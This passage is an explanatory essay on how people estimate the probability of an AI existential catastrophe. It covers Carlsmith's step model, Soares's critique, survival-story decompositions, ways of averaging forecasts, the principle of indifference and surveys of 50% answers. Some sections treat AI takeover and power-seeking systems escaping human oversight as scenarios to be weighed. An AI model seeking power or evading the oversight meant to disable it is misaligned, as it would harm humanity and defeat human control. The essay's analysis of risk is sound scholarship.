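He accepts the third point and calls his 5% a lower bound, even for the one kind of catastrophe he considers. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his steps. In the online discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubts that more than half of the risk comes from scenarios in which step 2 or step 3 is false. If exactly half did, the total risk would be about 10%.

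A commenter there objects to the result itself. A total of 5% or 6% means about 94% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. The commenter thinks this is far too confident if the catastrophe is in fact coming, because someone who carefully studies a true claim shouldn't end up so sure that it is false. But the commenter also acknowledges that careful people are often right to be confident that a specific thing won't happen. For example, if an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, nobody should expect to draw the magenta one, however long they have studied the urn.

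Carlsmith's main defence is that the alternatives have problems too. Someone who estimates the risk of catastrophe directly may overlook how many things have to happen first, and some events really do need many conditions. Another commenter, who forecasts geopolitical events, says good forecasters often use chains like this, although the longest he remembers using had four steps. He thinks they help because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, a confrontation between two countries makes war seem close, but a forecaster who lists the steps in between usually lowers her estimate.

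To check whether the number of steps had distorted his result, Carlsmith reduced the six to three, and the total was still about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking about the problem in six steps. A comparison with Soares is more informative, since Soares gave his own probabilities for much the same three steps:

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
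| Building the systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems in use cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Total | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, but both chains have three steps, so the number of steps can't explain most of their disagreement. The largest gap is in the last row, on whether people could still correct the problem after unsafe systems were in use. Soares probably thinks a correction is much less likely because he finds it more plausible that AI systems will improve very suddenly and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

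### Does safety need one success or many?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned but objects to its structure. He thinks survival requires many things to go right, while disaster can happen in many ways. For example, developers might have to find a way to make powerful systems safe and also notice if it has failed. Every company able to build such a system might have to use that method, even if it is losing money or racing a rival. On this view, someone estimating the risk should multiply the probabilities of the successes, and each step they add raises the estimated probability of disaster.

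Forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022). He thinks Carlsmith's framing may lead everyone who uses it to underestimate the risk, because it focuses on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a state where one is extremely unlikely. The difference matters most for a forecast with an end date, because a world could reach 2070 after several narrow escapes and still be in danger, with no reliable way to control its AI systems.

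A recent decomposition takes nearly the opposite view of survival. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
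- Some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. To find the probability of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier protections have already failed. They try the calculation for several imaginary people:

| Person | Barriers | Ban | Goals | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
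|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in good AI goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns show the chance that each protection succeeds. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their chances of failure for each protection differ by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each protection between a 5% and a 25% chance of success. They put the resulting probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure seems to be a mistake, since four protections that each have a 75% chance of failing have about a 32% chance of all failing.

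They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because a lower estimate requires high confidence in particular protections. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep her estimate of the total risk below 5%, she must still believe that good goals or oversight would have more than a 75% chance of saving humanity if such systems appeared.

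This result isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that estimates with different conditions, time spans or outcomes can't be combined directly, and these two differ in all three. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, not the decades up to 2070, and they count a collapse in human population as destruction even if some people survive. Their definition also covers people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their own lives, but not AI systems merely taking political control.

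Both structures can be right at different levels. If a scientific barrier makes extremely powerful AI impossible, that one protection is enough. But some of the four protections depend on many successes. A ban has to hold in every country with the necessary computers. Oversight has to catch every dangerous system for as long as such systems exist, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that small risks would build up over time. A risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. Soares's objection therefore applies most strongly to protections that people have to keep up, and hardly at all to a permanent scientific barrier.

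The protections may also fail together. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the model, Grossi (2025) argues that if a person has no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relationships between the protections make destruction more probable than it first appears. Suppose there are four protections, each of which fails half the time. If they fail independently, all four fail 6.25% of the time. But each failure may be a sign of a careless or divided world, in which the next protection is weaker. If the probability of failure rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 80% as the earlier protections fail, all four fail about 17% of the time. Grossi adds that nobody can be sure the model includes all the relevant possibilities, which is a problem for any list of survival stories or disasters.

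### When a long list exaggerates the risk

Listing many routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as listing many steps can shrink one. The forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft warns that people who see several paths to an event, none too improbable, may conclude too quickly that it is very likely.

One reason is that people are reluctant to give very low probabilities. Someone who never goes below 5% would estimate the chance of disaster at 64% if she listed twenty independent routes to it, even if every route was absurd. Specific stories are also easy to imagine, which probably raised the AI Impacts estimates for loss of control.

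Routes can also overlap. "AI helps terrorists make a virus" and "an engineered pandemic kills everyone" may describe the same event, so a person who lists both could count it twice. With six routes at 10% each, the total is 60% if no two can happen together, 47% if they are independent, and only 10% if they are six descriptions of one event.

Several checks can reveal whether a model has been pushed too low by its steps or too high by its routes:

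- **Estimate survival separately.** The probabilities of disaster and survival should add up to 100%. If they come to 70% or 130%, the wording has affected the answers. Carlsmith rewrote his steps in positive terms, but he made the new probabilities match the old ones (65% became 35%, 80% became 20%, and so on), so the exercise couldn't reveal an inconsistency. It works better if different people answer each version.
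- **Merge some steps and split others.** The total should stay roughly the same. If it falls every time someone adds a step, she is probably not giving the likely steps high enough probabilities.
- **Estimate what is missing.** If a quarter of the risk comes from scenarios outside the model, the total should be a third higher. Adding an "everything else" category makes a list complete on paper, but it helps only if someone has thought about what belongs there.
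- **Check for overlap.** For each route, the estimator should ask how probable it is if none of the earlier routes has happened. As a rough check, the combined risk can't be lower than that of the most probable route or higher than the sum of them all.

The source of the smaller probabilities also matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components, but nobody had collected expert estimates of these, so the paper uses rough guesses. They are loosely based on what well-known people have said about AI and on their estimates of the total risk. The guesses reasonably illustrate what those people might believe, but they don't independently support the totals because they are partly based on them.

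### Averaging different estimates

People who accept the same steps will still give different probabilities, so someone who wants a single number has to choose how to average them. That choice can matter more than any one step, as the response to Alex Bates's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) shows.

Bates wrote the essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. He collected estimates for the steps of Carlsmith's argument, mostly from people already interested in AI risk, and combined them into many artificial forecasts. About a third of these put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and about 8% put it above 35%. His headline figure was 1.6%, but a critic pointed out that the ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, about six times as high.

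For estimates of 1% and 50%, the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 25.5%. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which works as follows for the same two estimates:

1. Convert the probabilities to odds: 1% is 1 to 99, or about 0.0101, and 50% is 1 to 1, or 1.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root (with three estimates, the cube root, and so on): √(0.0101 × 1) ≈ 0.1005.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.1005 / 1.1005 ≈ 9%.

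The results differ so much because the arithmetic mean depends on differences in percentage points, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. Replacing 1% with 0.01% is a change of only about one percentage point, so the arithmetic mean barely changes. But it divides the odds by about a hundred, which lowers the geometric mean from about 9% to about 1%.

The arithmetic mean is right for a person who is unsure which of several probabilities applies. If one slot machine pays out 1% of the time and an identical-looking one pays out 50% of the time, a player who picks between them at random will win 25.5% of the time. If a win is worth $80 and a loss costs $20, she should play, since she gains about $5.50 per game on average. Someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose about $11 per game and would wrongly refuse. In the same way, a person who thinks AI is either fairly safe or very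 dangerous, and can't tell which, should base her decisions on the arithmetic mean, weighted by how plausible she finds each possibility.

The geometric mean of odds is often better for combining the forecasts of several people who are about equally well informed. It has some support from theory and from forecasting records, though the philosopher Toby Ord, among others, has questioned it. It also fits well with Bayes' rule. If new evidence triples the odds of a catastrophe, and every forecaster updates correctly, the group's odds also triple. The arithmetic mean lacks this property unless the weights on the forecasters also change. In the example, the forecasts of 1% and 50% would become about 3% and 75%, which average 39%, but applying the same evidence to the original mean of 25.5% gives 51%.

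A serious weakness of the geometric mean is that a single answer of 0% makes it zero, however high the other answers are. Some researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did answer 0%, so anyone using this method on their answers would first have to decide what to replace the zeros with.

Bates's forecasts are a difficult case because he built them from people's opinions but used them to describe the worlds we might be living in. The geometric mean is defensible for summarizing opinions, but the critic's 9.65% is the better figure for describing possible worlds, which is what matters for a bet or a policy. Combining different people's answers also risks losing the connections between steps, a problem Carlsmith noticed when he tried a similar method on his own ranges. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each. Their totals are 1% and 81%, which average 41%.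 Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives only 25%.

Bates cared less about the choice of average than his critics did. He thought the spread of the forecasts was the important finding, and compared acting on an average to buying trousers with 1.97 legs. If most possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are very dangerous, finding out which kind we live in is very valuable. One critic replied that the spread doesn't by itself show how useful safety work would be. An overall risk of 10% could mean that one world in ten is almost certainly doomed and the rest are almost certainly fine. Safety work would then seem nearly pointless only if it couldn't change which kind of world we end up in.

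## Does not knowing justify 50/50?

Not knowing whether advanced AI will be good or bad doesn't justify 50/50, or any other particular number. Published estimates of the risk from AI run from below 1% to over 70%, and some people conclude that nobody knows, so 50/50 is the only honest answer. But the number depends on how a person divides up the possible outcomes, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to choose one division over another.

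### The case for one half

At its strongest, the argument has three steps:

1. Advanced AI will turn out either good or bad for humanity.
2. Nothing we know favours one outcome over the other.
3. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" should therefore leave the probabilities unchanged. If p is the probability of a bad outcome, p must equal 1 − p, so p is one half.

The answer also looks modest. Someone who says 10% or 90% seems to need evidence, while someone who says 50% seems to claim nothing.

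The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used a form of it to define probability in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his definition, an event's probability is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number of all possible cases. This works only if the cases are equally possible, which for Laplace means we are equally undecided about them. He warns that working out how possible each case is can be very delicate.

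The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle of indifference its present name in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He also showed that the usual version leads to contradictions and tried to repair it.

### Where the principle works

The principle of indifference gives the right answer for dice. In *Problems for Probability*, the philosopher of science John Norton attributes this to physics: manufacturers make dice as perfect cubes and players roll them hard, so no face has an advantage. The equal probabilities therefore come from knowing something about dice. The principle, however, assigns equal probabilities whenever we have no reason to favour one outcome, even if we lack that kind of knowledge.

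Keynes shows how much a person has to know before she can use the principle of indifference. If she draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls, she can ignore the colours only if she judges that colour doesn't affect which ball comes out. It would matter a great deal if the black balls were iron, the white ones were tin and she used a magnet.

Nobody has found a physical symmetry between good and bad outcomes of AI like the one between the faces of a die. "Good" and "bad" are labels for two large collections of possible futures, and we can't tell from the labels how probable each collection is.

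### Different lists give different answers

A person who applies the principle to AI has to start from a list of outcomes. Several lists seem reasonable:

| List of outcomes | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Good, bad | 1/2 |
| Good, neutral, bad | 1/3 |
| Good, extinction, AI takeover, permanent tyranny | 3/4 |
| Huge benefits, moderate benefits, slight benefits, disaster | 1/4 |

The person knows the same things in every row, yet the probability of a bad outcome ranges from 25% to 75%. Someone who thinks building AI is worthwhile only if that probability is below 50% could reach opposite conclusions just by choosing a different list.

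Keynes shows the contradiction with a book whose cover nobody has seen. If we know nothing about its colour, "red" and "not red" each get a probability of one half, and so do "black" and "not black", and "blue" and "not blue". The book then has a 50% chance of being each of three colours, which adds up to 150%. The total is also 150% if someone asks separately whether AI will cause extinction, a takeover that leaves people alive, or a permanent human tyranny, and answers 50/50 each time.

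Another of his examples shows why counting the names of outcomes doesn't help. A man who knows nothing about population might think a stranger as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. Together, these judgments imply that the stranger is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if he had compared the British Isles with France directly, he would have called them equally likely. The number of names he knows for parts of the British Isles is no evidence of how many people live there. Likewise, writers may have named more ways for AI to end badly than to end well simply because disasters make better stories.

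### Quantities and dates

The principle has the same problem with continuous quantities. The best-known example is the cube factory from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version, in *Simplicity and indifference*, the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side under 1 cm is 1/2. But those are exactly the cubes with a volume under 1 cm³, and volumes run up to 8 cm³. If every volume is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. Van Fraassen considers it settled that neither this principle nor any other kind of logic can fix a unique probability.

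How good or bad AI turns out to be is also a matter of degree. Suppose every value from −100, for human extinction, to +100 is equally likely. Half the range is below zero, so the probability of a bad outcome is 50%. If someone then decides that extinction would be three times as bad as she had thought, the range starts at −300, bad values take up 300 of its 400 points, and the probability rises to 75%. But she has only changed her mind about how bad extinction would be, which is no reason to think a bad outcome is more likely.

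The speed of AI progress matters too, because a slower transition leaves more time to correct mistakes. Suppose that going from human-level to far superhuman AI will take between one and three years. (Keynes uses the same numbers in an example about the density of a substance.) If every duration is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the transition will take less than two years. But we could also describe the same range as speeds, from a third of the transition per year to all of it. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that it will take less than two years is 75%.

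A 50/50 answer also needs a date. About 7.4 decades remain until 2100. If the risk of catastrophe is the same in every decade, a 50% risk over the whole period implies a risk of about 9% per decade, since (1 − 0.09)^7.4 ≈ 0.5. A 50% risk in each decade would give humanity only a 0.5^7.4, or about 0.6%, chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe.

| When she says 50/50 | Risk in the next decade | Risk by 2100 |
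|---|---|---|
| For the whole period to 2100 | 9% | 50% |
| For each decade | 50% | 99.4% |
| For each year | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The problem remains even if the risk isn't assumed to be constant. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% for the next decade and also at 50% for the whole period to 2100 must believe there is no chance of a first catastrophe between 2036 and 2100.

### Can a better rule rescue one half?

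Statisticians often use a more general rule, maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 and a 90/10 split has about 0.47. The rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that fit the known facts, so it can use partial information. If a person has good grounds for putting extinction at 10% and knows nothing about the three other outcomes on her list, she gives each of them 30%. But the result still depends on how she lists the outcomes. With no other information, the rule gives each outcome one half if she lists two and one third if she lists three. For the cube factory, she would have to choose a starting distribution for the cubes' sizes, which is what she was trying to find.

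Keynes tried to settle which list of alternatives to use by applying the principle of indifference only to alternatives that can't be split into further possible alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails this test because it includes black and blue, and he concluded that the principle never applies to a statement and its denial. "Bad" splits into extinction, takeover and tyranny, and "good" splits too, so under his restriction the principle can't justify 50/50 for AI.

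Norton argues that we can't always split possibilities until nothing more divides, because some can be divided forever. The possible colours of a book form a continuous spectrum, so any range of colours contains smaller ranges. Assigning equal probabilities to equal ranges of wavelength also gives different results from assigning them to equal ranges of frequency. Possible futures are at least as hard to divide up, since extinction alone could come in any year and in countless ways.

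Even a complete list of possible outcomes doesn't show that they are equally likely. Two coins in a collector's display can show heads and tails in four ways, but the collector probably wants visitors to see both sides, so one head and one tail is by far the most likely arrangement. Giving each of the four ways a probability of one quarter would underestimate the chance of that arrangement.

The fact that people care about whether AI turns out good or bad doesn't justify giving each outcome a 50% chance. The owner of a lottery ticket cares only whether it wins or loses, but that doesn't give her a 50% chance of winning, even if she has no idea how many tickets the organisers sold.

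Some philosophers still defend a version of the principle. Wilcox's *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* (2019) starts from the intuition that a person should become less confident in any one outcome as they consider more possible outcomes. This is plausible, but it counts against 50/50. Someone who starts with only "good" and "bad" and then realises that AI might make little difference either way should become less confident in both.

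### Do the unknowns cancel out?

Another defence of 50/50 is that unforeseen effects might cancel out, with every unforeseen harm matched by an equally likely unforeseen benefit.

Even if this is right, it applies only to unforeseen effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these have a 40% chance of deciding the outcome and are equally likely to make it good or bad. Suppose also that if foreseeable effects decide it instead, the outcome has an 80% chance of being good. The total probability of a good outcome is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80%, or 68%.

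The symmetry is also doubtful. A random change to a working machine is more likely to break it than to improve it, and human life depends on a narrow range of temperatures and a steady supply of food and oxygen. But people also notice unexpected effects, keep the useful ones and try to stop the harmful ones, which favours benefits as long as the harm leaves people able to respond. The two tendencies might balance, but that is an empirical claim and needs evidence.

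Norton argues that it is a mistake to infer equal probability from having no reason to prefer one outcome. He accepts that a person without reasons should treat the outcomes alike, but he denies that she must express this as a probability. Under complete ignorance, she would have to give the same support to "extinction", to "a takeover that leaves survivors" and to "one or the other". Probabilities can't do this unless they are all zero, because the probability of the third must be the sum of the other two. Keynes quotes the mathematician George Boole, who thought that the indefinite 0/0 represents entire ignorance better than 1/2 does. Some philosophers represent ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

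### Starting at one half and learning from experience

Laplace also proposed the rule of succession, a way to start from ignorance and then learn. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), introduces it with Laplace's question: how probable is it that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen every day so far?

The rule covers repeated trials that all have the same unknown chance p of success. At first, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so the probability of success on the first trial is one half. After n failures and no successes, one weights each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n failures in a row, and takes the average:

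∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

The probability falls to 1/3 after one failure and to 1/10 after eight. The formula works as if the person had seen one success and one failure before the trials began. So even this rule gives one half only to someone who has not observed anything.

Davidson applies Laplace's rule of succession to the arrival of AGI, treating each year of research since 1956 as a trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. That ten-year chance falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts one month.

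The choice of trials matters even more for an AI catastrophe. After n years without one, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of avoiding one for another m years. Counting from 1956 gives about 70 safe years and a 51% risk by 2100. This gives 50/50 little support, because for most of those years no AI system could have destroyed humanity, so surviving them is weak evidence about the systems to come. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives only about four safe years and a 94% risk. Counting the roughly 300,000 years in which nothing has destroyed humanity gives a risk of about 0.02%.

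Davidson's solution is to keep the learning rule and replace the 50% starting point with an estimate based on common sense and the history of technology. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A person using it chooses four things:

- the probability of success on the first trial
- how quickly failures lower that probability
- when the trials began
- what counts as a trial

Davidson used past research efforts and inventions to estimate the chance of AGI in the first year at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300. Starting from 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, because success that soon was unlikely anyway. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%.

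This solves the problem of trial length, because switching from years to months also lowers the first-trial probability, but it leaves open what to count. Davidson gets 8% by 2036 when he measures progress by researchers' working years and 15% when he uses computing power. Both were growing fast, which raises the estimates. Combining several versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he gets about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

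A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to Davidson's report, rejects the approach altogether and doubts that a "first trial" of AGI is a clear enough idea to have a sensible probability. The objection has some force, since research builds up gradually and doesn't start over each year. Davidson concedes that real progress isn't a series of identical trials but argues that his results depend mainly on the inputs. Those inputs are his own judgements, so the method makes a forecaster's assumptions easier to see but doesn't make them correct.

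His prior also deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AGI is. It put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%. Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey could use that evidence, and they expected a similar milestone much sooner.

### Estimating the risk by counting catastrophes

One entry in the Future Fund's competition, for which Bates also wrote his essay, criticises people who divide the future into "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" and then move towards 50/50 out of modesty. It argues that they are overlooking a huge variety of other futures. It then lists 29 other ways in which humanity could meet disaster, including nuclear war, an asteroid and bulletproof dinosaurs, and uses them to estimate the risk of losing control of AI:

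1. Nobody should be more than 80% sure that an AI catastrophe is more probable than any given rival on the list. So each rival has a 20% chance of being at least as probable, and on average 5.8 of the 29 will be.
2. Humanity has a 70% chance of suffering some existential catastrophe. Half of this belongs to causes that nobody has thought of, which leaves 35% for AI and the 29 rivals.
3. AI must share the 35% with 5.8 rivals that are at least as probable, so its share is at most 35% divided by 6.8, or about 5%.

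The criticism of the two-item list is fair, but the new estimate depends just as much on how the possibilities are listed. With ten rivals the limit would be about 12%, and with 290 it would be about 0.6%. The entry counts deadly viruses, bacteria and fungi as three rivals but all kinds of AI takeover as one scenario. Dividing AI takeover into five scenarios, and treating each as the entry treats the whole, would give each a limit of about 4.6%, and together they could reach 23%.

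The first step is also flawed because the 29 comparisons all involve the same AI catastrophe, so they aren't independent. Suppose the 20% doubt is about whether losing control of AI is a serious danger at all. Then there is an 80% chance that the AI catastrophe is more probable than every rival and could account for nearly all of the 35%. There is a 20% chance that all 29 rivals are at least as probable, which limits the AI catastrophe to about 1%. With the same list and the same 80%, the average limit is now about 28%, more than five times the original figure.

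### People are not ignorant about AI

Even if someone found the right list, the principle still wouldn't apply, because it requires that nothing relevant favours either side. Keynes's more exact version allows relevant evidence, but only if it bears on each alternative in the same way.

This condition is hard to meet even for strange questions. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of one half to the statement "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", because nobody knew anything about such a thing. Keynes asked whether Jevons would also have given one half to the statement that the coefficient is a perfect cube. Few numbers are perfect cubes, so anyone who understands the term has a reason to give a lower probability.

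People have evidence about whether advanced AI will be good or bad. Developers want products that work, and they can test many of them before release. Earlier technologies have made most people richer and healthier. But companies under pressure from rivals may release systems too early, and nobody has any experience of controlling machines that outperform humans at everything. These facts aren't symmetrical, so a person who weighs them and arrives at 50% is making a judgement about the evidence, and she has to explain why the two sides balance.

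We can also have evidence but find it hard to weigh. A doctor who is unsure how to interpret a patient's two conflicting test results still knows how common the disease is and how often each test is wrong, so she doesn't default to a 50% chance of disease.

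## What would it take to defend a 50% estimate?

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% can defend this as a tentative estimate if she lists the outcomes it covers and says how much probability each one contributes. To defend it as a confident estimate, she must also show that new evidence is unlikely to change it much. But she may not mean a number, because many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

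### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "I don't know"

In the 1990s, several surveys asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and got suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The excess appeared when people had to come up with a percentage themselves, but not when they chose from a scale showing the possible answers. People who thought aloud while answering often used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a probability.

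In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) compared answers to the same questions with and without a scale. The results suggested that people who say 50 in this sense may choose almost any number once they see a scale, so it would be a mistake to treat their 50 as a rough "medium".

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports a much larger test from the Netherlands, in which 5,366 people answered eighteen questions, mostly about their chances of dying, catching flu or getting heart disease. Each person used one of three randomly assigned formats: typing a percentage, clicking on a line from 0% to 100%, or clicking on the same line and then adjusting the answer under a magnifier.

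| Format | Answers of exactly 50% | Answers of 50% after rounding to a whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Typed percentage | 13% | 13% |
| Line from 0% to 100% | 3% | 9% |
| Line with magnifier | 1% | 8% |

The middle column exaggerates the effect. The two lines recorded clicks to two decimal places, so a person aiming for 50% might have registered 50.37%. When the answers are rounded, the plain line reduced the number of 50s by about a third.

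Answers on the line were more spread out but still meaningful. People's estimates of their chance of dying within ten years should rise with age, and they rose at least as clearly on the line (a correlation of 0.49) as when people typed a number (0.43). People who did worse on a test of basic numerical skills gave more 50s (11% after rounding, compared with 7% for the others).

Answers of 50% also reflect less knowledge than other answers. In an earlier study, *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know. The estimates of those who said they didn't know were less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists.

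In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) identified uninformative answers of 50% without asking people to explain them. He used an American survey from 1999 to 2001 about a $1,000 investment in a fund. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values it might have a year later, then the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who gave $600 as the lowest value should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than $500, so an answer of 50% contradicts her earlier answer. From such contradictions, Gouret concluded that at least 65% of the 50% answers contained no information.

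But the 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers he identified. Most of the others were also round numbers, such as 10% or 20%. An AI researcher who writes 10% may therefore be guessing as much as one who writes 50%.

None of these studies asked about AI. Most AI researchers are good with numbers, so fewer of them probably confuse the phrase with the percentage. But people have less to go on with superintelligence, which nobody has experienced, than with flu. Using a scale may not remove the problem completely. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* suggests that for many people in Britain an average risk "feels like" 50%, or the middle of a slider. Vague wording seems to make the problem worse. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found fewer surplus 50s when experts' judgements included numbers than when they came only in words. Someone who reads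 that AI poses a "meaningful risk" may therefore conclude that the chance is fifty-fifty, even though the expert didn't say so.

When people in the American Health and Retirement Study gave a 50% chance that shares would rise, the interviewer asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were about equally likely or were just unsure about the chances. The same follow-up question works for a 50% answer about AI, because a person who says she is just unsure hasn't given an estimate yet.

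### A Harvard audience with an average of 50%

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

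Kestin and Soares used AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent disempowerment but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The middle range, 40–60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip". Kestin and Soares calculated averages by counting each answer as the midpoint of its range.

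| 89 people who answered both times | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Range containing the median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Share who put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Share who were very or completely confident | 17% | 28% |

The mean of 50.5% doesn't show that people in the audience thought the odds were even. The "before" column would look the same if only seven of the 89 had chosen the middle range and the rest were split between a group averaging about 16% and a group averaging about 80%. Those who chose the middle range may have meant 42%, 58% or "no idea", and its label practically encourages people to choose it when they have no idea.

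The audience was also unusual because it was made up of people willing to spend an evening on a book with that title. Only about half of the roughly 180 who came answered both surveys. AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Part of the difference may come from the instruction to assume that nobody restrains the companies, and part from the two years between the surveys. The 50.5% figure doesn't represent the public's estimate, and it isn't evidence about the risk itself.

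After the event, 29 people chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. Familiarity with the subject made a large difference. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine moved up and none moved down. Their average rose by 12 percentage points, and they became much more confident. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down, but ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

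Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, so they can't tell how much of the change came from good arguments and how much from a persuasive speaker or a wish to fit in. They were also the speaker and the moderator. The survey does show that about an hour was enough to shift the newcomers' estimates by 12 points.

### Two coins

Resilience is how little a credence would move if new evidence came in. Two people can both say 50% and differ enormously in resilience.

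The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, imagines a coin that may be weighted towards heads or tails by an unknown amount. If every possible bias is equally plausible (a uniform prior), the chance of heads on the first toss is 50%. The chance of heads on the next toss is also 50% for a second coin that has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses.

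Each coin then lands heads three times in a row. With a uniform prior, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

For the first coin this is 4/5, or 80%. For the second it is 504/1,005, or 50.1%.

| | Coin of unknown bias | Coin tossed 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| The same after three more heads | 80% | 50.1% |
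| Chance, before those tosses, of three heads in a row | 25% | 12.5% |
| Range that has a 95% chance of containing the coin's true bias | 2.5% to 97.5% | 47% to 53% |

The third row shows that the coins differ in more than how confident we feel. For the unknown coin, each head makes another one more likely, so the chance of three in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one quarter. Someone can treat the two coins alike when betting on a single toss, but not when betting on three heads in a row. If she could watch a few tosses before betting, she would learn a lot about the unknown coin and almost nothing about the other.

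titotal applies the same idea to p(doom) with an imaginary person, Harriet, who can't decide between three views of AI. She gives 5% to the view that AI will improve explosively and almost certainly kill everyone. She gives 70% to a slower course of events with a 1% chance of doom, and 25% to the view that AI is mostly hype and the risk is tiny. Her total is 5.7%, nearly all of it from the first view. titotal recommends keeping track of all three views as well as the total, because news often bears on only one of them. An article about poor security at biological laboratories, for example, should raise Harriet's risk on the second view and leave the other two almost unchanged.

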